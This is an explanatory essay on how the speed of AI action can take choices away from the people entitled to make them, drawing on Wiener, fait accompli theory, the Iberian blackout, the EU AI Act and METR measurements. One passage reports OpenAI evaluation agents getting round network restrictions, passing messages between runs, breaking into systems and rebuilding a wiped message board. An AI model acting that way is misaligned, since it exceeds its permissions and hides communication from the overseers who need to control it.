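# AI Decision Speed, Human Deliberation and Who Gets to Choose

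## What is at stake when machines act faster than people deliberate?

Automated systems trade shares, balance power grids, pick out military targets and write software, and they often finish a step before a person could read a description of it. Officials, legislatures and publics take longer because they have to notice that there is something to decide, hear the people it affects and agree on an answer. For more than sixty years, writers on automation, and later on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), have asked whether this difference in speed is only an inconvenience or changes who decides. The worry is a *transfer of choice*, in which a decision takes hold before the people entitled to make it can respond, so someone else has in effect made it.

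### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) is the classic statement of the worry. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He disputed the popular belief that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing because people made it. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But machines already did some narrow tasks far faster than people, so that understanding might come long after the task was over, too late for human criticism to be useful. An owner can therefore lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than he is, or even much less intelligent. Wiener also thought that learning machines could show originality, but his argument from speed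 does not depend on that.

Wiener took the mechanism from physiology. People steer by feedback, which means they act, see the result and correct. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. An owner with a working off switch is in much the same state if the machine acts faster than he can learn what it is doing. He can stop it, but he doesn't know in time that he should. Wiener's example is a bottle factory whose owner has set it to maximise output. Unsalable bottles pile up, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

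Wiener gives no figures, but invented ones show how the owner's time to react depends on the machine's speed. Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day more than anyone will buy, each bottle costs 10 cents, and the owner has $900,000 to lose. The surplus costs him $5,000 a day and ruins him in 180 days. In general he has K/(cq) days, where K is his capital, c the cost of a bottle and q the daily surplus, so his time does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. If he checks his stock once a quarter, he will survive. But if the line speeds up until the daily surplus is ten times as large, he has 18 days, and a quarterly check comes too late.

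*Deliberation time* is how long the people entitled to decide take to notice a matter, weigh it and respond. For the owner, it is the time until the next stock check plus the time he takes to act on what he finds. The *reversal window* is the time after an act during which people can still undo it without unacceptable loss. For him, it is at most those K/(cq) days. Speeding up the line shortened the window but did not change his deliberation time.

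Still, this is a slightly odd example for an argument about speed, because six months is ample time to look into a warehouse. A critic could blame the bankruptcy on negligence or on a badly chosen goal, since a factory set to maximise profit might have stopped by itself. Wiener would have agreed about the goal. He concluded that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene before it finishes, its owners had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". They have to know what they want at the start, whereas a slow machine would let them work it out as it runs.

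### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Wiener had emphasized checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Samuel had written one. The program in his *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* lost to him at first but eventually beat him. Samuel was not alarmed, and in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and maintains that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that the machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied.

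Samuel held to this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought Wiener's followers did civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

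Samuel is right that the bottle factory's owner asked for maximum output and got it. But Wiener could agree, because his argument is about when the owner discovers the consequences. By 1981 Samuel himself credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but he drew no conclusion from this about whether people could still supervise it.

"Subsidiary intentions" is also a broad phrase. A program that derives its own intermediate steps does so at its own pace, and the programmer who supplied the rules may not know where they have led. The intentions in Samuel's account also belong to the *programmer*. If software settles a matter that a town or an electorate had the right to settle, the residents gain little from knowing that the choice traces back to some human being. Taken literally, his account implies only that their choice has passed to whoever wrote the instructions,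 or to that person's employer.

Advance instructions also can't cover every situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes Wiener's warning about purposes, then describes a problem with relying on an operator's express instructions. If powerful AI systems work at superhuman speed, people may be unable to direct them immediately and continuously. The systems would then have to make sound decisions by default, in situations nobody foresaw and without explicit instructions. Such systems would be quite unlike Samuel's machine, which can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

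### The operational gap

AI creates two mismatches of speed, which are often discussed as if they were one. The *operational gap* is that an AI system completes a single act, in milliseconds to hours, before a supervisor has time to judge it. The *institutional gap* is that AI capabilities and deployments change within months, while laws take years to change.

The operational gap matters most for *AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. Definitions vary, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works between starting and stopping. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, and a person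 who was watching could follow most stretches. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, which puts the user *in the loop*. A user who switches on automatic approval and watches the work is *on the loop*, able to interrupt when something looks wrong but no longer asked for consent before each action. Newer users ran about 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic infers that they had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

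With a person in the loop, the machine waits, so its speed should be harmless, but only if the person actually deliberates. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public sources, cites Bode and Watts's worry that the human in the loop is becoming a rubber stamp, pressing a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing or why. With a person on the loop, the machine does not wait, and the supervisor has to notice a mistake and stop or undo it within the reversal window.

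*Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats real-time monitoring as impossible for systems that act faster than people can react, and suggests reducing the speed or scope of their decisions to what supervisors can handle. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains the problem in more detail, using a safety engineering method that traces accidents to failures of control. A controller who receives feedback too fast to react to it has to act on predictions instead, and predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor. If the system is working against its controller, the outcome depends on which of them observes, orients, decides and acts faster. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in critical infrastructure such as power and water, identifies a "speed-oversight gap" because AI systems can outpace monitoring, validation and approval, which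 opens periods when they act unobserved or irreversibly.

These arguments concern what speed makes possible. Anthropic's data on what agents were doing in late 2025 and early 2026 are less alarming. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) by its customers' systems, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, a looser standard than approval of every act, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these ratings. More important for Wiener's argument, Anthropic could examine the calls only one at a time and could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to. Rating each act separately would have missed the problem in the bottle factory, because any one bottle is easy to put right.

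A supervisor needs more than time to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements for human intervention: people must know enough to see that something is wrong, have time to react, and have a way of halting or limiting the activity that works in practice. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. In that case, dependence has closed the reversal window, perhaps over years, without any single fast act.

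### The institutional gap

Wiener wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales have to act together, whichever is faster, and he extended the point to processes much slower than a human life, such as political history and the growth of science. AI development and legislation also run on very different time scales. A US Congress lasts two years. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* recounts that in about that time, AI went from a tool best known for looking things up and making images to models that solve complex multistep problems, write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, while lawmaking remained incremental.

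Governments can move faster than that when they skip the legislature. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. So the slow part is having elected representatives weigh a question in public and bind everyone to the answer, but this process also gives the answer its authority.

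Organisations much smaller than a state can also lag. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. At one point OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Acting faster in May would not have helped much, because they could not yet interpret what they saw, which is almost exactly Wiener's ataxia. These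 were specialists looking at their own systems, and a legislative committee would start with less understanding than they had.

Closing one gap may not close the other. An automatic cut-off that trips in a millisecond does not settle whether a company should run such agents at all. Nor does a well-drafted statute help an operator whose system has acted before she can react. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical control (whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system) and institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). They propose that AI companies publish both how long they take to build and how long they take to check. They hold that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

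### Why shared prohibitions do not close the gaps

Perhaps neither gap would matter much if machines kept to rules that nearly everyone already accepts. Human rights are the obvious candidates, such as the bans on torture, arbitrary killing and discrimination. Nobody needs to deliberate about these rules again at the moment of action, so designers can try to build them in, and a system can follow them without slowing down.

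Prohibitions remove some options but usually leave many. Even if a system obeys every shared norm, there may be several futures it could bring about that those norms don't forbid. Unless only one remains, obedience doesn't determine which one comes about. That depends instead on the system's objective, a default setting, or which acceptable option the software happens to compute first.

In a hypothetical power shortage, software has two seconds to decide whose supply to cut. It could black out the factory district, rotate short cuts through every neighbourhood, or spare the customers who pay most. All three options are lawful and violate nobody's rights, but they put the burden on different people, and residents may well disagree about which is fairest. The software picks one without waiting for them to agree, because the delay would bring down the grid.

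If prohibitions were added until only one future was left, people would not agree on the additions. People who disagree about taxation can agree to ban torture partly because the ban leaves taxation open. A rule that chose between tax systems would be one side's programme. Rules face a further difficulty in addressing the institutional gap because they cover only what their drafters foresaw or what courts can stretch them to cover. Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries.

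*If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (Palfrey, 2026) gives examples of the ordinary political questions that remain, such as how a liberal democracy should balance surveillance against civil liberty and what justice requires in a society of deepening inequality. In Palfrey's view, AI cannot decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. That is doubtful as a description of what software does, because a system that acts on an objective brings about one outcome and rules out others, whether or not it has decided anything in his sense. His point still holds as a claim about authority, because nobody has given the system or its developer the right to settle such questions for everyone else.

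A defender of human rights could object that these rights do more than forbid. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, so a system that settled public questions by itself might breach a shared norm. This is surely right in flagrant cases, such as an official using software to cancel an election. It is much less clear when a company's agents change how millions of people find work or news through many lawful transactions, because the article concerns government and the company does not govern. The article also sets no minimum time for the public to respond.

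## How can acting first settle a choice that belonged to others?

A thermostat switches on the heating in a second, and nobody loses any authority. An argument that speed moves choices from one party to another needs premises that separate the thermostat from the troubling cases. No single author states them all together. The following version is a reconstruction, in which a choice has moved when four conditions hold at once:

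1. *Options*: several permissible courses were open when the actor acted.
2. *Entitlement*: someone other than the actor had the right to choose among them.
3. *Timing*: the deliberation time of the people with that right is longer than the reversal window.
4. *No prior authorisation*: no rule or limit that those people set in advance covers the act.

### Testing the conditions

Acting first takes a choice away from others only if there was more than one acceptable course. Software that starts a hospital's backup generator when the mains fail takes no decision away from the hospital's board, because the board had no acceptable alternative. Where there are alternatives, acting first takes the choice away even if the people entitled to choose would have picked the same course. If a neighbour fills in your ballot for the candidate you prefer, you haven't voted, even though the count is the same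 as if you had.

Entitlement is the least settled condition. Being affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a right to make it. A new bakery may ruin the one next door, but the neighbouring owner had no right to decide whether it opened. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, raise this problem when they ask who should vote on a risky initiative. Two of the three parties able to carry it out may be in favour while almost all of the millions it would affect are against. They think it might be morally preferable to let everyone affected vote, but they leave the question open. Constitutions mostly settle who decides on public money and public law. Where no law yet assigns the decision, a complaint that someone has taken a choice depends on showing that it belonged to someone else.

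The timing condition compares deliberation time with the reversal window, so an act's speed alone doesn't determine whether it meets the condition. Concealing an act lengthens deliberation time because people have to notice it first. The length of the reversal window depends partly on how much money those people can spend.

A reasonable middle position is that a prior authorisation covers an act when the people who gave it could foresee acts of that kind and on that scale, and can still withdraw their permission. Requiring an authorisation to name every act would be impractical, since even a bus driver would need specific approval to brake. But if an instruction to act in the public interest were enough, it would cover almost anything.

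People can remedy this by authorising acts in advance, so that the fourth condition no longer holds. They can also address the timing condition by shortening deliberation or by lengthening the reversal window, for example with a cooling-off period or an easier way to undo the act. Removing the options or the entitlement would also end the complaint, but people would lose the choice they were trying to protect.

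### An invented case: 400 contracts in a weekend

Suppose a regional government lets its departments buy electricity through AI agents. A department may sign any supply contract worth up to €1 million a year. The legislature plans to decide soon whether the region should rely on gas or build wind farms and storage. One weekend, gas suppliers offer good terms, and the agents sign 400 ten-year contracts at €1 million a year each. Every contract is lawful, and together they commit the region to spending €4 billion. The legislature meets 21 days later, can vote the same day, and will pay at most €100 million to get out of them.

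Suppose also that the cancellation fee on each contract rises by r euros a day as the suppliers spend money on fuel and equipment. Cancelling n contracts on day t then costs n × r × t euros. If the legislature will pay at most L euros to cancel them, the reversal window lasts L/(n × r) days.

| Cancellation terms | Cost of cancelling everything on day 21 | Reversal window | Has the choice moved? |
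|---|---|---|---|
| Free for 30 days | Nothing | At least 30 days | No |
| Fee rises by €10,000 per contract per day | €84 million | 25 days | No |
| Fee rises by €20,000 per contract per day | €168 million | 12.5 days | Mostly |
| Fee of €500,000 per contract from signing | €200 million | None | Mostly |

The agents work equally fast in all four cases. When the cancellation fee rises by €20,000 per contract each day, an emergency session in the first 12 days would keep the choice with the legislature, because its €100 million would cover cancelling all 400 contracts. On day 21 the legislature can afford to cancel only 238, so it has kept part of the choice. When the fee is €500,000 from the moment of signing, no session could come early enough to cancel them all, and the legislature needed either a limit set beforehand or a delay before the contracts became binding.

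The agents' speed matters because it increases n. A human purchasing officer who signs two contracts each working day would have signed 30 by the time the legislature met. Cancelling them would cost about €6 million, even with the fee rising by €20,000 a day, and the legislature could tell her to stop. The limit of €1 million a year per contract was safe partly because people sign slowly, which keeps the total down. The agents stayed within that limit but signed too quickly for the total to stay low. Had the legislature also capped the total at €50 million a year, the agents would have had to stop after the fiftieth contract.

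L also matters, because a richer region willing to spend €200 million could have cancelled everything in each of these cases. The same act at the same speed can therefore take a choice from a poor public but not from a rich one.

### Accept the change or pay to undo it

Scholars of international relations study an armed version of this problem. A *fait accompli* is a change that one side makes before others can object, leaving them to accept it or bear the burden of undoing it. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, studies how states use it to take land. His data cover 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid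 a war. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) quotes an earlier count by Altman of 112 land grabs by fait accompli, and few by coercion, between 1918 and 2016.

Acting first works because it changes the question the other party faces. A government that would have refused to hand over an island may not think the island worth a war once foreign troops are on it. Even if it has months to think, that doesn't help, because taking the island back would have meant a war even in the first hour. In the contracts case, the €500,000 fee that applies from signing has the same effect.

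Seizing territory breaks a widely shared rule, but the contracts don't, so the 1956 nationalisation of the Suez Canal is a closer parallel. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, cites it as a fait accompli that was neither gradual nor coercive. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised a company incorporated in Egypt and promised to compensate its shareholders, so he had a respectable claim to be acting lawfully.

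Altman's dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to gain by fait accompli and an opponent who tries to prevent it by drawing red lines. His slides for NSI (2018), a US research company, recommend deterrence and reversal over defence. He calls declaring a clear policy "no panacea" and thinks a tripwire often works better. The allied troops in West Berlin were a tripwire, because their presence meant that an attack would involve their governments. A civil equivalent might be a statute that automatically voids contracts above a set total. Altman warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a fait accompli, and the same objection would apply to a government that used such a statute to bind its successors.

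### Control of the agenda

By the time the legislature in the invented case meets, its debate has shifted from which energy the region should use to whether to spend €168 million on cancelling contracts. In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues missed a form of power by studying it only where people openly made decisions. They called it *nondecision-making*, in which someone confines decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

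This complicates the options condition. If someone has kept the alternatives off the agenda, it may look as if there was nothing to choose, when the choice happened earlier and out of sight. Fast action can also narrow an agenda, because alternatives may expire before anyone proposes them.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions that result from covert control from those that result from a general "mobilization of bias", a bias in how institutions work that nobody has to direct. The distinction matters when a software company sets a ten-year default. The company might have chosen it to keep rivals out of the market, or its engineers might have copied the number from an old template. The legislature's agenda is narrowed in the same way in both cases, but only in the first did somebody use power over the legislature.

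### The most optimistic actor decides

The next mechanism, which Bostrom and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*, doesn't require anyone to want power. It arises when several parties want only the common good, any of them can carry out an initiative alone, and each goes ahead if it estimates that the initiative's value is positive. Because the estimates contain random errors, a harmful initiative will happen if even one party overestimates its value by enough. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, even when the group's average is accurate. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the parallel with auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

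If each of n parties has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% error rate, that chance is 41% for five parties (1 − 0.9⁵), 65% for ten and 99% for 44. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all twenty.

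Although the formula doesn't include time, speed matters because it keeps the errors independent. Given a month, nineteen sceptical governments might talk the twentieth out of its mistake or prevent it from acting. The curse can also operate slowly. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two European rabbits, believing that a few could do little harm, and they multiplied until nobody could undo the release. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when an act can be reversed, though reversing it would still waste resources and people might not notice the damage in time.

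The independence assumption may not fit AI agents well. If ten agents run on copies of one model and always make the same mistakes as each other, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls back to 10%, but whenever one goes ahead, all ten do.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their information and reasoning, correct for the curse individually, or defer to the group, for example through a majority vote. Fast machines may have no time to confer, but an agent can defer without communicating by going ahead only if it judges that a majority would vote in favour. It can also correct for the curse on its own by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before it acts. In one worked example, where the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each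 of four only when its estimate exceeds 1. A designer could build such a threshold into an agent beforehand. This would reduce mistakes, but the agent's owner would still be deciding for everyone else.

Unilateral action also has defenders. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their advice would have helped in the past, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of initiative.

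Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Ellsberg acted alone and could not take the papers back, but voters learned something they needed to judge the war. He took a decision about secrecy from officials and arguably returned a larger one to the public. The four conditions concern only whether a unilateral act took someone's choice, not whether it was beneficial.

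### Who ends up with the choice?

We can test who received a choice by asking who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently earlier. If the departments in the contracts case told their agents to lock in long terms, the choice went to the *deployer*, the organisation that runs the system. If the ten-year term was a default that no department looked at, the *developer* made the region's energy policy, perhaps without knowing that the region was debating it. The same default could determine energy policy in fifty other regions at once. A state may hold the choice if it has power over the developer, as the US government showed when it used export controls against Anthropic.

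It makes sense to say that the system itself received the choice only when it worked out its own steps and no person's instruction explains them. The OpenAI agents that built a new message board after the company wiped the old one come close. People who could not foresee the board didn't choose it, even if it can be traced back to the programmers' rules, as Arthur Samuel would have done. Saying so doesn't require believing that the agents have a will.

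Sometimes people lose a choice they were entitled to make and nobody else gains it, so "transfer" is the wrong word. Many systems, each following its own settings, may together produce a result that no owner, developer or government picked, as can happen in trading crashes. The people who lost the choice are in some ways worse off than if a company had made it for them, because a company can be held accountable.

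### Reversals, second movers and delegation

People can undo most first moves, and the timing condition already excludes those cases. Anthropic's low count of irreversible actions is consistent with this. But the contracts, like Wiener's bottles, were easy to put right one at a time. The fee rose by €20,000 a day, so on day 21 the region could have cancelled any single contract for €420,000, but it could not afford to cancel all of them. Even an affordable reversal requires somebody to gather a majority and act, whereas the change stays in place if nobody does anything.

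A second objection is that second movers often win. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain had retaken them by mid-June. According to the notice of Altman's book, miscalculated faits accomplis have started many wars since 1945, which the first movers did not want. A legislature is an unusually strong second mover because it can change the law under which the first mover acted. So "whoever acts first decides" is too strong as a general rule. But Britain had to fight a war it had not wanted to get its islands back, and a legislature that wins after years of litigation has also had to fight for something it would otherwise have had without effort.

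One could also object that people don't lose a choice by delegating it, and the protection of electrical grids is the best evidence for this. A protective relay measures the voltage or frequency at a power plant and disconnects the plant within a fraction of a second when the reading passes a set limit, without human approval. The relay could have been set differently, and regulators are entitled to choose the settings. The disconnection is over before an engineer could read the alarm, but nobody has lost a choice, because people argued about the limits beforehand.

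People argued at length over the settings that determine when a generator disconnects from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for these settings. In a reply to stakeholders, NERC (2011) went through the exceptions that let a generator disconnect inside the "no trip zone", where it should normally stay connected. The timetable in NERC's draft *PRC-024-3* (2019) starts with a request for revision in December 2018, followed by a month of comments and then two 45-day comment periods, the second ending in August 2019. NERC's *PRC-024-4* (2024) revises the standard again.

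Grid engineers apply something like the timing condition. Guidance from the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E, 2016) allows a grid less time at high voltage where automatic devices bring the voltage down, and more where people have to do it.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people affected at around 50 million. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, gives the sequence. Plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current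 lines to France and Morocco were down. The last link to France, a direct-current line, failed at 12:33:24, according to Power Magazine. Digital Substation, a trade publication, dates the first disconnections to 12:32 and puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds. Power took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

This was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Some of the power in an alternating current, called *reactive power*, flows back and forth without doing any work, and a surplus of it pushes the voltage up. Many generators absorb some of it, which holds the voltage down. NESO, the British system operator, explains in its account of the event that generators also have settings that disconnect them when the voltage threatens their equipment. Each disconnection protected one plant, but the grid lost whatever reactive power that plant was absorbing, so the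 voltage rose further and the next generator reached its limit.

Several older rules left the grid exposed to this. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants began to disconnect. Under a rule from 2000, Spanish renewable plants absorbed or supplied reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not have to respond to the voltage. Batlle and colleagues note that solar capacity grew from 5 gigawatts in 2018 to over 35 in 2024, so by the day of the blackout the rule applied to a very different grid. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the system, worked as planned in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

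ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause for the blackout, which Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, quote as being described as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Not every plant followed the rules. According to Batlle and colleagues, the Spanish government found that nearly 22% of the 850 plants generating the most that day were not keeping to their required ratio. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that some plants had protection set to disconnect below the required voltage limits, and that investigators could not establish why most of the early disconnections happened. The evening before, a gas plant due to help control the voltage had dropped out, and the grid operator chose not to replace it.

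The blackout doesn't support putting a person in the loop either, because the part of the system that waited for people was too slow and more automation might have helped. Spain's operators connected *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, also notes that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such equipment.

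Authorising each part did not authorise what the parts did together. Regulators had approved the voltage range, the fixed ratio and the load-shedding plan, but nobody had approved a sequence in which all of them operated and two countries lost power. Regulators can't reasonably be expected to foresee every combination, but it is reasonable to ask that somebody have the job of testing how the settings interact and the power to change them. Portugal's position was worse. None of its plants had disconnected before 12:33:18, and it lost its whole supply partly because of Spanish rules that Portuguese voters had no say in.

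EPRI describes persistent overvoltage in Spain before the blackout, with frequent disconnections. A reform to let renewable plants help control the voltage had been under discussion since a public consultation in 2020. Batlle and colleagues recount that the grid operator sent the regulator a draft in 2021, the regulator decided on a trial in 2022, and a final version arrived in November 2024 and was still awaiting approval at the time of the blackout. After about five years of discussion, the regulator passed the rule within days of the government's report in June 2025, so the pace of deliberation depended on how much its members felt they had to hurry. On 23 July the Spanish Congress voted down a wider bill to strengthen the grid, although all the main parties in the electricity industry appeared to support it.

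## How far do legislatures lag, and who decides in the meantime?

Spain's electricity regulator spent about five years on a single rule about voltage. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI systems and their makers, will have taken more than seven years from its first draft until the last of its main duties takes effect. Whether that is slow depends on how much AI changes in seven years, so measuring the institutional gap requires tracking the pace of both the law and the technology.

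### The AI Act's calendar

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states negotiated over the text, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its first rules, bans on certain practices, did not apply until February 2025. Duties for the makers of *general-purpose models*, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. The same law moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

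The technology changed while the negotiators were at work. The Commission's draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months into the process, and the negotiators added a chapter on such models. To identify the most capable ones, they presumed a "systemic risk" when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, which owes much of its ability to *inference-time scaling*, or computing for longer before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that this technique may undermine thresholds based on training computation, because developers can now improve a model without using more computation to train it.

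That report, to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the institutional gap as a mismatch in which what a law regulates can change before the law is in place. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They don't conclude that legislatures should simply hurry.

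The AI Act is only partly an example of this mismatch. The negotiators managed to cover general-purpose models because a draft is easy to change while people are still negotiating it. They also expected their threshold to become outdated, so they gave the Commission the power to adjust it without a new law. But the draft became hard to change at about the time the technology shifted again.

### What doubles every seven months

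The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a model by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can complete. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. Professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and AI models then tried the same tasks about eight times each.

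Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as t increases, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

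METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The horizon is therefore not a measure of how long a machine can run unattended. A longer horizon means that an agent can do more between human checks, and its speed means that a supervisor has to check sooner.

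The table sets the two clocks side by side. The later rows assume that the 207-day trend continues, which is an extrapolation.

| Step in the AI Act | Months since the proposal | Doublings at 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 64 | 9.3 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, December 2027 | 80 | 11.7 |
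| Duties for AI in regulated products, August 2028 | 88 | 12.9 |

The horizon therefore doubles about six times in the 40 months from proposal to entry into force, growing about 55-fold. The growth is 32-fold at the slow end of the confidence interval and nearly 150-fold at the fast end.

The pace since then looks faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the 131-day rate holds, the horizon will double almost four more times during the 16-month postponement of the high-risk duties. But these newer rates are less certain than they look, because METR had timed people on only five of the revised set's 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

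By spring 2026, the time-horizon measure was reaching its limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged her forecasts for software much too conservative because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Specialists can therefore tell legislators less precisely than a year earlier how far the law is behind.

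### How much of this reaches the world

Six doublings of a test score don't mean that anything a legislature regulates has doubled six times. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier ones. A model's horizon for 80% success is also four to six times shorter than its horizon for 50%. Even the human times depend on who does the task. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times.

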